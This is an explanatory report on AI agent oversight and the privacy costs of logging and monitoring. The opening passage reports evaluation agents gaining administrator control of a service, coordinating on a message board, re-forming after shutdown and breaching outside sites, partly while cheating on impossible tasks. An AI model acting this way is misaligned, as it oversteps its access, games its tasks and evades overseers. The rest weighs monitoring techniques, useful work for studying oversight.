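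On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. But the incident response leaders didn't yet know about the message board or understand its importance. By the evening of July 8, agents had set up another one and were online again. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

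These dates come from OpenAI. METR was assigned to examine what the agents did between June 26 and July 13, but not how OpenAI detected or investigated it, so nobody outside the company has published a check of who knew what in May and June.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach for about a month before it told anyone in Australia. The company says it wanted to complete its investigation and send a detailed account, but now accepts it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. On September 10, it emailed a public inbox that researchers use to report security flaws, which was a poor way to tell a government that its agent had broken into a government website.

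The Australian side then lost more time, according to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny. Services Australia, which runs the portal, read the email on September 11, informed the country's cyber security agency on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Of the 96 days between the breach and that request, roughly 54 passed before OpenAI noticed, 30 while people at OpenAI knew but had not told Australia, and 12 while the information was in an Australian inbox or with Australian officials.

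Hugging Face showed that a company can give notice of an attack before it has all the facts. Its first announcement, three days after the attack ended, mentioned only limited internal datasets and service credentials. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the company added a detailed timeline of the attack on July 27, later corrected its stated length, and on July 30 corrected what it had said about other companies' involvement. The early announcement also prompted OpenAI to get in touch. Waiting for a complete account avoids embarrassing corrections, but it gives everyone else less time to check their own systems.

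Even after OpenAI understood what had happened, it took more than a week to shut everything down. It stopped the evaluation on July 20, and by July 23 staff had reported that all work with that family of research models had ended. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. Without a tool for finding running agents, staff can stop only the ones they know about. OpenAI says it is building a company-wide tool that can find and halt evaluations by type.

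### How common such incidents are

Three incidents can show how oversight fails, but not how often. Calculating a rate requires the total number of incidents and the number of agents running, and companies publish neither.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. An agent that leaves no record and causes no obvious damage will probably never appear in the news, so missing records are more common than published incidents suggest. Companies that search their logs will also seem to have more incidents than companies that don't. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it went looking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Incidents may have been becoming more common, or companies may only have started to check.

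There are certainly more than three cases, since METR documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These can't be used to estimate a rate for commercial products either, because the conditions may be very different. In the July evaluation, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found in preliminary tests that the instructions and software from its public products reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

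An office agent that moves appointments is therefore much less likely to behave this way, though nobody knows how much less. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the companies' findings. If companies also published how many agent runs they had checked, outsiders could begin to estimate how often these incidents happen.

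## What privacy and security risks does oversight itself create?

Records that let an overseer check an agent also reveal information about the people the agent serves. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues call this the traceability paradox in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*. A medical agent that could make a catastrophic mistake needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients. A security agent that monitors the devices in a home needs a human overseer, who can then monitor the household too.

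Jenkins and colleagues developed the idea at a three-day workshop in Valencia in March 2026. Thirty experts from academia, industry and government worked in three groups. Each participant wrote down ideas alone, discussed them with a few others, and then helped the whole group sort them into themes. They spent one day on future uses of agents and their risks, one on what makes those risks hard to address, and one on possible research and policy. The facilitators summarised each day's results to set up the next day's discussion.

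A workshop like this can show which problems well-informed people take seriously and connect concerns that lawyers and engineers often discuss separately, but it can't measure how often logs harm anyone. The opening presentation may also have steered the participants, because its example was OpenClaw, an agent with unusually broad access. Evidence that the paradox matters in practice has to come from what products record, who can read those records, and what has gone wrong.

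### How a log comes to describe a life

An agent that handles a person's payments, prescriptions and search queries produces a single log that joins them in order, whereas a bank, a pharmacy and a search engine would each hold only one part. Chan and colleagues add that an agent's activities may be easier to monitor than a person's own, because they pass through one company.

Records of an agent's routine tasks can reveal sensitive information. Suppose the clinic's receptionist has a personal agent at home that, in one week, reads her messages aloud every evening, cancels two gym classes and pauses her cat food deliveries. Jenkins and colleagues point out that frequent requests to read messages aloud can reveal something about a person's eyesight, and that a pet-care agent's delivery schedule can show when a home is empty. A system that sorted data into "sensitive" and "ordinary" before logging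 it would probably misclassify all three facts as ordinary.

The log also contains information about people who never agreed to be recorded. If a patient's daughter emails the clinic about her mother's memory problems, the agent reads the email and a full trace includes a copy. The clinic can't solve this by asking for consent, because the information arrives with the email and the mother hasn't written to anyone.

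Consent also works poorly for the user. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that shares its user's address with a restaurant while trying to book a table. If the booking fails and the agent tries somewhere else, the first restaurant still has the address. If the user withdraws consent halfway through a task, other agents working on it may not find out.

The clinic already holds the emails and patient records, which limits what a log of them adds, but the log can have different readers and a different deletion date from the originals. If the daughter later asks the clinic to delete her email, the staff may forget the copy in the log. Patients also have an interest in the log, since Maria Lindqvist would need it to show that her message went to Martha. The traceability paradox is therefore a better argument for recording less than for recording nothing.

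### Whether a flow of information fits its setting

The same entry can be harmless when one person reads it and intrusive when another does, so deciding what to record is only part of the problem. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains this with her theory of contextual integrity, in which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting where people shared the information. Those norms depend on the people involved (the sender, the recipient and the person described), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes between them (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, *SPILLAGE*, 2026).

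Consider the clinic's log entry for the message about Maria's "heart clinic follow-up". Three readers might open it.

| Reader | A flow that fits | A flow that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Marsh | Checking whether Maria knows about her new appointment | Looking up a neighbour who is another doctor's patient |
| IT administrator | Using the time and error code to find out why the message was late | Learning that Maria is a heart patient |
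| Provider | Processing the text so that the agent can do its work | Keeping the text to study which patients reschedule |

Maria's diagnosis isn't secret from everyone, so a rule that marks it "confidential" doesn't help much. A rule that lets all clinic staff read the log doesn't help much either. Dr Marsh has a good reason to read the words "heart clinic" in one situation but not in another. The IT administrator rarely needs to read them, even though administrators often have the widest access.

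The theory works best where people already agree on the norms. Some participants in the Valencia workshop wanted to stop applying it to agents, because many of the settings where agents work have no settled norms yet. Others thought the basic idea was sound but researchers would have to apply it differently. Medicine has old and fairly clear rules about who may know what, so the theory suits the clinic. It is harder to apply to the receptionist's agent at home, which may deal with her shopping, her health and her friends within a few minutes.

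### What employers can read

The clinic's log also contains information about its staff. An employer with the right subscription can read much of what employees ask an AI system and what it does for them, according to Google (2025), OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* and Microsoft's guidance for administrators.

| Product | What authorised administrators can get |
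|---|---|
| Google's Gemini app | Prompts and responses, which they can search by user and date, then export |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Conversation messages, including chats that the user has locked with a PIN |
| Claude Enterprise | Transcripts of many agent sessions, including prompts, responses, tool calls and results |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompts and responses, with references to the files used |

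Some of these arrangements would surprise an ordinary user. Locking a chat with a PIN only controls access within ChatGPT, though a user could easily assume that it stops anyone else from reading the chat. Anthropic records sessions run on an employee's computer as the requests reach its servers, so the employer doesn't have to install anything on the machine. Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and responses in hidden folders in users' mailboxes, according to *Copilot Retention, Auditing and eDiscovery* (Jay_Cotton, 2025). In the Gemini app, an employer's retention rules and legal holds override the user's deletion settings (Google, 2026).

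Employers' access to users' conversations may also be growing. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI revised its enterprise privacy terms on May 28 to state that workspace administrators can view, export and delete users' conversations. The earlier terms said that only users could view their own conversations. Part of this change was probably a correction, since OpenAI already offered employers access to conversations through its compliance tools.

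Providers set some limits. Only a workspace's owner can grant access to the text of ChatGPT messages. Anthropic offers one type of key that opens only an activity feed, which it keeps for six years and which records who did what and when, but not what anyone wrote. Microsoft lets administrators begin with anonymised figures for the whole organisation, although an alert about a particular person shows the prompt, the response and any sensitive information together. OpenAI says that on the smaller ChatGPT Business plan, members don't automatically see each other's chats or coding-agent activity.

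This shows what employers can do, but not how many do it. An employer may turn these tools on to satisfy an auditor and never read the chats.

The clinic has a strong case for some access. It is responsible for the patient records, and the practice manager would need to know if the receptionist told the agent to copy the patient list to her own email account. She was also using the clinic's system to do the clinic's work.

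An agent's transcript can reveal more about a worker than the finished work does, because it includes half-formed questions, abandoned drafts and the time taken to approve each action. If a receptionist asks the agent whether back pain would entitle her to lighter duties, she has also disclosed her back pain to her employer. If the log shows that she approved six messages in ten seconds, her manager could unfairly treat this as carelessness or set it as the target for everyone else. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how people work and intensify surveillance.

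More records don't necessarily produce more accountability. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that extra monitoring can appear to solve the problem even if nobody has gained the authority to intervene or put things right. For example, a dashboard of the receptionist's prompts wouldn't help Maria unless someone at the clinic was also responsible for answering her complaint. The clinic would therefore do best to separate investigation from routine reading, so that the practice manager can open the relevant transcript when something has gone wrong without browsing the others.

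### Protective visibility

Users may want to see some of what an agent does, but not all of it. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) studied this for AI companions, agents that people treat as friends or partners. These agents can remember past conversations, activate on a timer and send messages without being asked.

The researchers first examined the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects: four companions, four assistants, one system meant for both purposes, and three components. They found that much of what these systems do with personal information never appears in conversation. The assistant GAIA treats only the user's statements as evidence about the user, while the companion Miru also stores the model's impressions, which the user never confirmed. Information may also seem deleted but remain stored. The assistant Leon marks a record as deleted but removes it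 permanently only after a retention period, and a component called Ombre Brain moves faded memories to an archive instead of erasing them.

Some users don't want the obvious remedy, which is to show them everything. Feng, Xiao and Shen also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions, and several had chosen to see less. One worked hard to connect an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Another let hers write diaries undisturbed, but demanded a deletion when it disclosed her occupation in a forum post.

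From this, the researchers derive a principle that they call protective visibility. Users don't have to review everything an agent writes for itself, but they should always be able to inspect and correct two kinds of activity:

- Records about the user, including the agent's guesses and whatever remains after a request to forget.
- Actions that affect the outside world, such as public posts, purchases and messages to other people.

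The evidence behind the principle is thin. The researchers read the code but didn't run it, and commercial companions may work differently. All ten interviewees were women recruited through one social media platform, and nine described their companions as romantic partners. The principle may not apply to agents that only do tasks, since few people will feel they owe a booking agent any privacy.

The principle is still useful at the clinic because it starts from the person who needs protection. Maria could ask to see and correct what the agent has stored about her, and the practice manager could review every message it sent. Neither would need the agent's intermediate drafts to do this. The receptionist could also see anything the agent had concluded about her, such as "prefers not to phone patients".

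The line between the agent's own notes and records about a person won't always be clear. A companion's diary about its day will probably mention the user, and a draft at the clinic may contain a diagnosis. A designer would have to classify records by their content rather than their labels in the software. The pen pals also deserve some protection, since they are real people who received the letters that the user chose not to read.

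*From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) describes phone users who could see when apps were accessing their data and when they had done so before, but had no way to respond to tracking that seemed to extend across accounts and devices. For some, seeing this could deepen the feeling that they had little control. Protective visibility avoids part of this problem by requiring that users can correct what they find.

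### What websites learn from an agent's clicks

Besides its overseers, every website an agent visits can watch it and record what it types, clicks and scrolls past. Roh and colleagues tested how much of this information a shopping site would receive without attacking the agent.

They invented shoppers and wrote requests that mixed facts the task required with facts it didn't. In one of their examples, a person wants affordable glucose test strips. The agent's instructions also reveal a divorce and an income of $1,000 a month. The site has to learn about the diabetes to sell the strips, but not about the divorce. An agent could still disclose the divorce in four ways:

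| | Stated outright | Implied |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | Searches for "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" | Searches for "blood glucose for single mom" |
| Clicking or scrolling | Selects a filter labelled "Recently Divorced" | Scrolls through party supplies for single mothers |

The researchers gave 180 tasks on Amazon and eBay to two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, each with three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs. Every combination disclosed unnecessary facts. The counts for Browser-Use with GPT-4o were:

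| Type of disclosure | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, stated outright | 182 | 58 |
| Typed, implied | 325 | 62 |
| Clicked or scrolled, stated outright | 905 | 28 |
| Clicked or scrolled, implied | 45 | 58 |

Roh and colleagues conclude that agents disclose five times as much through their behaviour as through text, based on outright disclosures on Amazon (905 through behaviour and 182 through text). Including implied disclosures brings the totals to 950 and 507, a ratio of less than two. On eBay, the same agent disclosed more by typing (120) than by clicking or scrolling (86), while AutoGen's outright disclosures there came mostly from its behaviour (342, compared with 46 from typing). A filter that checked only text would therefore miss many disclosures, but the share would depend heavily on the site and the agent.

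The counts also don't measure harm. Some of the unnecessary facts were trivial, such as a preference for Bluetooth. A language model judged what an observer could infer, and nobody tested whether Amazon or eBay had stored the information or drawn the same conclusions. The three OpenAI models are now old. Roh and colleagues also found that commercial web agents varied widely in how well they protected privacy.

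In a small test with 13 shoppers, telling the agent to avoid irrelevant information raised the disclosure rate from 58.9% to 86.0%, perhaps because the instruction drew the model's attention to that information. Removing the unnecessary facts before the agent started worked much better. With Browser-Use, this raised the share of completed tasks by 6.7 to 17.9 percentage points in five of the six combinations of website and prompt style, and lowered it by 3.3 points in the other. At least for shopping, then, protecting privacy this way mostly made the agent more useful. *GuardianAgentFlow* (2026) also reports less leakage when a separate checker reviews what an agent is about to disclose.

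A checker like this creates its own privacy risk, because it has to be told which facts to protect before it can recognise an unnecessary disclosure. The model that judged the shopping agents received each shopper's full prompt, with the private facts labelled. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in its proposed agent for managing a user's privacy choices, which would need sensitive data about the user's behaviour. It proposes storing that data on the user's own device and keeping only general preferences, not a detailed history. This would reduce the exposure, but *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) warns that a privacy agent with broad and lasting permissions could still become a single point of failure.

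### Logs and monitors as targets

Agent logs also attract thieves because they collect valuable material in one place. Suppose a supplier emails the clinic a password for its ordering website. Once the agent reads the email, a log of full inputs and outputs will contain the password. That copy remains even if the receptionist deletes the email, and people without access to her mailbox may be able to read it.

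Commercial products work in much the same way. The transcripts that Anthropic provides to employers include any text that Claude reads through a tool, up to 10,000 bytes per result by default, which is enough for dozens of passwords or access keys. If a coding agent opens a configuration file containing a key, the key could end up in the transcript.

Companies then make further copies. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days and advises customers who need them longer to download them continuously. It lists more than a dozen companies whose security and legal products can receive the data. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview* describes a service that copies conversation, coding-agent and memory records into a customer's own data store. Enkrypt AI, which sells monitoring software, says in its documentation that its product covers prompts, tool calls, results from connected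 apps and the contents of uploaded files.

Each copy of a record is another chance for it to leak. If a record exists in *n* places and each has a probability *p* of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For illustration, if *p* is 1%, keeping five copies instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 1% to 4.9%. The formula assumes that leaks are independent, but one stolen administrator password might open several copies at once.

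Monitoring tools also need broad access, which makes their credentials valuable to attackers. One Claude Enterprise key can have permission to read every user's chats, files and agent sessions, and a customer can add permission to delete user content. These deletions are immediate and permanent. An attacker who stole a key with both permissions could copy the staff's chats and then erase them. The clinic can reduce this risk by giving its monitoring software a read-only key and keeping its own copy of important records.

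Users' data can leak from a developer's own logs or from an outside analytics company. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, which it used to analyse visits to its developer website. The data included names and email addresses, but no chats or passwords. Neither case involved the log of an agent at work, and two incidents aren't enough to establish how common such leaks are.

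A monitor that reads hostile text can also be misled by it, so Jenkins and colleagues argue that developers should expect attacks on oversight mechanisms and defend against them.

The people who oversee agents also need oversight. OpenAI records every authenticated request to its compliance system, and Anthropic's activity feed can show a customer when an Anthropic employee has accessed the customer's data. These records contain little personal information compared with the chats, so keeping them adds fairly little privacy risk, but they are useful only if someone at the clinic reads them.

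The strongest argument for logging is that attacks are much harder to discover and investigate without it. The Medicare breach was discovered only through old records. A clinic that kept no logs would avoid the risk of having them stolen, but it might never learn that somebody had stolen its patient list.

### When privacy measures remove the evidence

Privacy measures can cause this problem too, even when used as intended. An investigator can use a record only if the company still has it, can read it, and hasn't removed the important part.

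Retention periods are the simplest example. The clinic needs to keep its logs for longer than it usually takes to notice a problem. Suppose a 30-day limit had applied to the records in the three 2026 incidents described earlier. The exposure at Meta lasted about two hours, so the records would still have existed. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to its agents about a week after it ended, so records of the break-in would also have existed, but those from late May, when the first warning signs appeared, would have been deleted. OpenAI found the Medicare breach after 54 days, more than three weeks after the records would have been deleted.

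Some customers don't have even 30 days, because Anthropic excludes sessions with zero data retention from the transcripts it provides to employers. If an organisation turns off the compliance system, it can never recover the activity that the system would have recorded while it was off. Anthropic does record that somebody turned it off, so an investigator would at least know about the gap.

Administrators lose more information when users delete some records than when they delete others. After an employee deletes an ordinary Claude chat, an administrator can still see that it existed and when it was deleted, but not its contents. If the employee deletes an agent session that ran in Anthropic's cloud, the system no longer returns it at all. The administrator can't tell whether the employee deleted a private question about her health or evidence of a theft.

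Encryption protects records from thieves, but investigators also need the key to read them. Some organisations manage their own encryption keys for Claude. If such a key becomes unusable, Anthropic's system still lists the session but returns an error instead of the transcript. An attack that disables the clinic's key would therefore also lock the practice manager out of the records needed to investigate the attack.

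Redaction can remove the detail needed to spot a mistake. If the clinic's software replaced every patient's name and number in the log with the word "patient", the log of the Lindqvist case would show only that the agent searched for a patient, moved a patient's appointment and messaged a patient. The job would look correctly done, because the only mistake was confusing two people. Giving each woman her own code in the log would have preserved the evidence without using either name.

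Privacy measures can also help people who want to misuse an agent. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some business customers could use models without logging and could turn off the safety filters. This may be reasonable for a bank with valuable secrets, but if a customer with these permissions misused the model, the provider would have no warning at the time and no record afterwards.

Privacy advocates have good replies to much of this. Any stored record can leak, and most are never used as evidence. A provider that promises to keep no records can still monitor activity live and block an obvious attack. A company can also keep records briefly by default and preserve them when an alert arrives, much as Google lets employers place a legal hold on selected users' data.

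These replies work best for problems that somebody notices quickly. A hold can't bring back what the company has already deleted, and a live monitor won't help with a mistake it doesn't detect. The clinic should therefore look at how people discover its mistakes. Maria will find out about a missing message within days, when she turns up on Thursday and Dr Marsh isn't there. But if the agent pays a supplier twice, the clinic may not notice until the accountant reviews the year's accounts.

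## Can an agent be overseen without exposing everything it handles?

An agent can largely be overseen without exposing everything it handles, provided the overseer knows in advance what to ask. A practice manager who wants to know whether any message went to the wrong patient needs only that answer, not the text of every message, but an investigator who doesn't yet know what went wrong needs to see much more. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests judging any technique by whether developers, regulators, courts and affected users can each answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

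Eight techniques can help. Each still requires somebody to trust somebody.

| Technique | What the overseer learns | What stays hidden | Whom the parties must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking without storage | Which rule an action broke, and when | The content, once the check ends | Whoever runs the check, to delete the data | No second look at old activity |
| Redaction | The order of events, with codes for people | Details that the software recognises | Whoever can reverse the codes | Missed details and lost context |
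| Monitoring on the user's device | What the agent sends out | The monitor's records, from everyone but the user | The software on the device | A short delay and missed details |
| Aggregate analysis | Common patterns | Individual conversations | The company that does the counting | Rare events disappear |
| Tamper-evident log | The entries that its owner discloses | All other entries | Whoever writes the entries | An outside party has to hold a short code |
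| Trusted hardware | The output of an agreed program | The data the program reads | The chip maker and the program's reviewers | Special servers and repeated code reviews |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a precise statement is true | The data behind the statement | Whoever wrote the data | Heavy computation |
| Two-party access | Everything in an opened record | Records that stay closed | The key holders, not to collude | Delay and lost keys |

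### Checking without storing

Software can check an action while the data is in memory and then delete the content. The clinic's rule for messages already works almost like this. After comparing the phone number on a message with the patient's record, the software could keep only a line such as "message rule, 10:14, passed". The practice manager could use these lines to count how often the rule held a message back, but nobody could recover a message's content from them.

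Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier, but enforcing them rarely requires a transcript. To avoid paying an invoice twice, the software has to store the numbers of paid invoices, not the emails the invoices came in. A limit of 50 messages an hour needs only a counter.

A provider can monitor all its customers' agents by running classifiers over their traffic and discarding whatever the classifiers don't flag. Customers have to trust the provider to delete the rest, because an auditor can inspect the provider's software and storage but can't rule out a copy somewhere else.

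The main cost is that nobody can go back and look again, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare breach.

One compromise is a temporary buffer that holds the last few hours of activity and continually overwrites anything older. The software saves the buffer only if an alarm goes off, much as a dashboard camera saves the minutes before a crash. The buffer has to cover the time it takes to notice a problem. One hour would have been enough for the escape that OpenAI's monitor caught in September, but the Hugging Face case would have required 11 days.

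### Redaction

Redaction works much better on some parts of an agent's record than on others. A tool call has labelled fields, so software can replace the patient number every time. With the patient codes suggested earlier, the record of the Lindqvist mistake might read:

> Moved appointment for patient K7. Searched by surname: two results, K7 and Q3. Sent message about K7's appointment to Q3.

The software can generate the codes with a secret key, which the clinic should keep away from the people who read the log.

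Emails and search results are harder to redact, because the software first has to recognise which words are personal. *AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) tested a monitor that finds personal data with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detection tool. On two sets of 100 text samples, it found 75% and 52% of the personal details. At those rates, a clinic that redacted its logs this way would miss between a quarter and a half of the personal details in them. Of the items the monitor labelled as personal data, 14% in one set and 36% in the other were wrongly labelled, and redacting those could remove useful evidence.

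Language models can also leave sensitive details in their summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 3 on 100 invented medical chats, instructing it to summarise them without personally identifiable information. The summaries still disclosed the person's age in 22% of cases, gender in 53% and disease in 49%. The instruction mentioned names and addresses but not diseases, so the model may have followed it as written. But in a small town, a person's age, gender and disease together could be enough to identify them.

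### Monitoring on the user's device

A monitor on the user's own computer can read everything the agent sends without creating a copy on another company's server. AudAgent, the system that Zheng, Chen and Hu built, does this for agents whose control software runs on the device:

1. Before the agent starts, four language models read the provider's privacy policy. Each turns it into rules about what data the agent may collect, why, who may receive it and how long the agent may keep it. AudAgent keeps the rules that at least three models found, and the user can add more in ordinary language.
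2. While the agent works, AudAgent intercepts the traffic between the control software, the model and outside tools. Presidio searches the text for personal data without sending it anywhere.
3. AudAgent compares each item it finds with the rules. A built-in hierarchy of terms tells it, for example, that a rule about "contact information" covers email addresses.
4. A page in the user's browser shows where the data is going and marks violations in red. In blocking mode, AudAgent also stops the transfer.

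In one test, an agent running on Claude had to look up a friend called Bob and complete his contact details. The user's rules prohibited sharing personal email addresses with outside tools. The agent included Bob's email address in a request to a search tool, and AudAgent flagged it.

In another test, all four agents refused to enter a US Social Security number into a web search tool. When the researchers disguised the search tool as a tool for saving files, the agents running on Claude and Gemini used it. The DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation first, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. None of the four providers' privacy policies specifically protected these numbers, so a monitor that enforced only those policies might have allowed the transfer. AudAgent has a built-in rule that blocks it.

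AudAgent caused little delay, adding 0.51 seconds to a task with Claude, 0.23 with GPT-4o and 0.12 with Gemini, plus an average of 3.71 seconds to start up. Zheng and colleagues give the lower end of the range as 0.29 seconds in their text, but their table shows 0.12.

The detection rate is a bigger problem. If a task involves three personal details and the monitor has a 75% chance of finding each, it will find all three only 42% of the time (0.75³, assuming the misses are independent). If the chance of finding each is 52%, it will find all three 14% of the time. AudAgent is probably more reliable for Social Security numbers, which follow a fixed pattern, than for a sentence about someone's memory problems.

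AudAgent also can't detect what a company does with data after receiving it. It estimates how long an agent keeps a detail by checking whether the detail reappears later in the task, so it can't verify a provider's promise to delete chats after 30 days. Because the user controls the monitor, it is better at protecting users than at policing them. For example, a receptionist who wanted to steal the patient list could turn it off.

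### Patterns across many conversations

Some overseers don't need to know about any particular person. A provider may want to know what people use its agents for, and a researcher may want to know which tasks people hand over. *Clio* (2024) introduced a system Anthropic built to answer such questions, partly because people couldn't read millions of messages a day and partly because reviewers might have to read distressing material.

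Clio prompts a model to answer a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user is trying to do, and to omit identifying details. Clio then groups similar answers and drops groups that are too small. Another model describes each remaining group, and a third checks the descriptions for personal information.

In a 2026 pilot of the system, now called Anthropic Insights, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. METR's study used Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the researchers received only categories and totals, not the conversations. The Stanford group still learned that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This finding could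 help designers decide where an agent should ask for approval.

The privacy protection also makes errors hard to catch, because nobody can compare a category with the conversations in it. Some questions that worked well when the researchers first tried them on a public set of chats produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will always find one. An overseer could easily mistake the result for evidence of widespread harm.

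Before sharing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who tried for two weeks to identify users and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues had more success against a copy of Clio they ran themselves. They mixed invented medical chats with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset, then acted as an outsider who could plant conversations in the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, they recovered the correct diagnosis in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess from the known facts. With other companies' models, the rate was as high as 81%. The abstract gives a figure of 65%, which doesn't match either result.

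The attack became much less effective as the dataset grew. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, it extracted a diagnosis with high confidence for only 2% of targets, but all of those diagnoses were correct. Clio's automatic privacy check approved all 163 group descriptions from which the researchers had extracted a diagnosis in an earlier test.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic, and human reviewers would then read the descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know a study's details in advance. The Imperial College audit doesn't settle this, because it tested only what someone could learn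 from the published results. The risk to an ordinary Claude user is probably small because the attack is inconvenient, but the system doesn't make it impossible.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee by limiting how much any one record can affect the published result. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that differ only in that one has an extra record. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

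Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the results look almost the same with or without the extra record, so an attacker learns little about that record, whatever else the attacker knows.

Suppose a health regulator asks the clinic how many patients had an appointment moved by the agent last month, and the true answer is 400. The clinic adds random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε, which has density (ε/2)e^(−ε|z|) at z. Adding or removing one patient shifts the count by at most one, which changes the probability density of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. The definition therefore holds with δ = 0.

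With ε = 1, the noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t), so it stays between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. The regulator also asks how many patients received a message meant for someone else. The true count is one, and that patient is Martha Lindqvist.

| True count | Range of published answers, 95% of the time | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 397 to 403 | The agent moved about 400 patients' appointments |
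| 1 | −2 to 4 | Very little |
| 0 | −3 to 3 | Very little |

If the regulator investigated every clinic with an answer above 0.5, it would have a 70% chance of catching a clinic with one misdirected message, and a 30% chance of investigating a clinic with none. If 1,000 clinics had only one misdirected message in total, the regulator would investigate about 300 clinics needlessly. Raising the threshold to 5 would reduce this to about three, but the chance of catching the clinic that misdirected the message would fall below 1%.

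Cleverer noise wouldn't solve this problem, because reliably distinguishing a count of one from a count of zero would break the guarantee that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Setting ε to 10 would make Martha's case visible, but it would also raise the limit on the ratio of probabilities from 2.7 to about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. The regulator could instead have a trusted body combine all the clinics' counts and add noise once. If the total were 400 misdirected messages, the regulator would learn that there was a serious problem, but not which clinics to visit.

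Repeated questions also weaken the guarantee. In the worst case, the ε values add up, so twelve monthly answers at ε = 1 protect a patient only as well as one answer at ε = 12.

### Urania compared with Clio

Urania, developed at Google, applies differential privacy to the kind of summary that Clio produces. It groups conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise to the size of each group. A model then takes a sample of conversations from each group and chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common. Another model writes the summary from these keywords without seeing the conversations, so it can't repeat details from them.

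This protection makes the summaries much less complete. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The total ε below includes 1 for the group sizes and 1 for choosing the list of keywords.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 90.7% |
| Very low | 17 | 72.3% |
| Low | 14 | 46.1% |
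| Medium | 8 | 27.1% |
| High | 5 | 7.8% |

Even the "high" setting has five times the ε of the clinic's example. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high one, and Liu and colleagues couldn't determine which topics had disappeared. A reader might not notice the loss. When a language model compared individual summaries, it preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, although it rated the quality of both systems' summaries very low.

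Urania withstood the same attack better than Clio. When Annamalai and colleagues limited themselves to confident guesses, all their guesses against Clio were correct. Against Urania, only 15% to 51% were correct at ε = 25 and 58% to 100% at ε = 50, depending on the model. Both settings are so loose that the formal guarantee provides almost no protection, since e^25 is about 72 billion. The noise still helped, because it sometimes put an unrelated disease into a summary.

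Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, not one person, so somebody with twenty conversations has much weaker protection. A Google study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), nevertheless used it to analyse image requests. *SHIP* (2026), a newer method with formal guarantees, addresses another limitation, which is that earlier methods mostly count one attribute at a time. They might show how often agents make payments and how often agents fail, but not how often payments fail.

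### Logs that can reveal one entry at a time

A regulator investigating Martha's complaint needs the entry about her message, as well as evidence that the clinic hasn't altered it since. A Merkle tree can provide this without revealing the rest of the log. It uses a hash function, written H here, to compute short codes like the digest in a signed web request. Suppose the log has eight entries and the message to Martha is entry 3:

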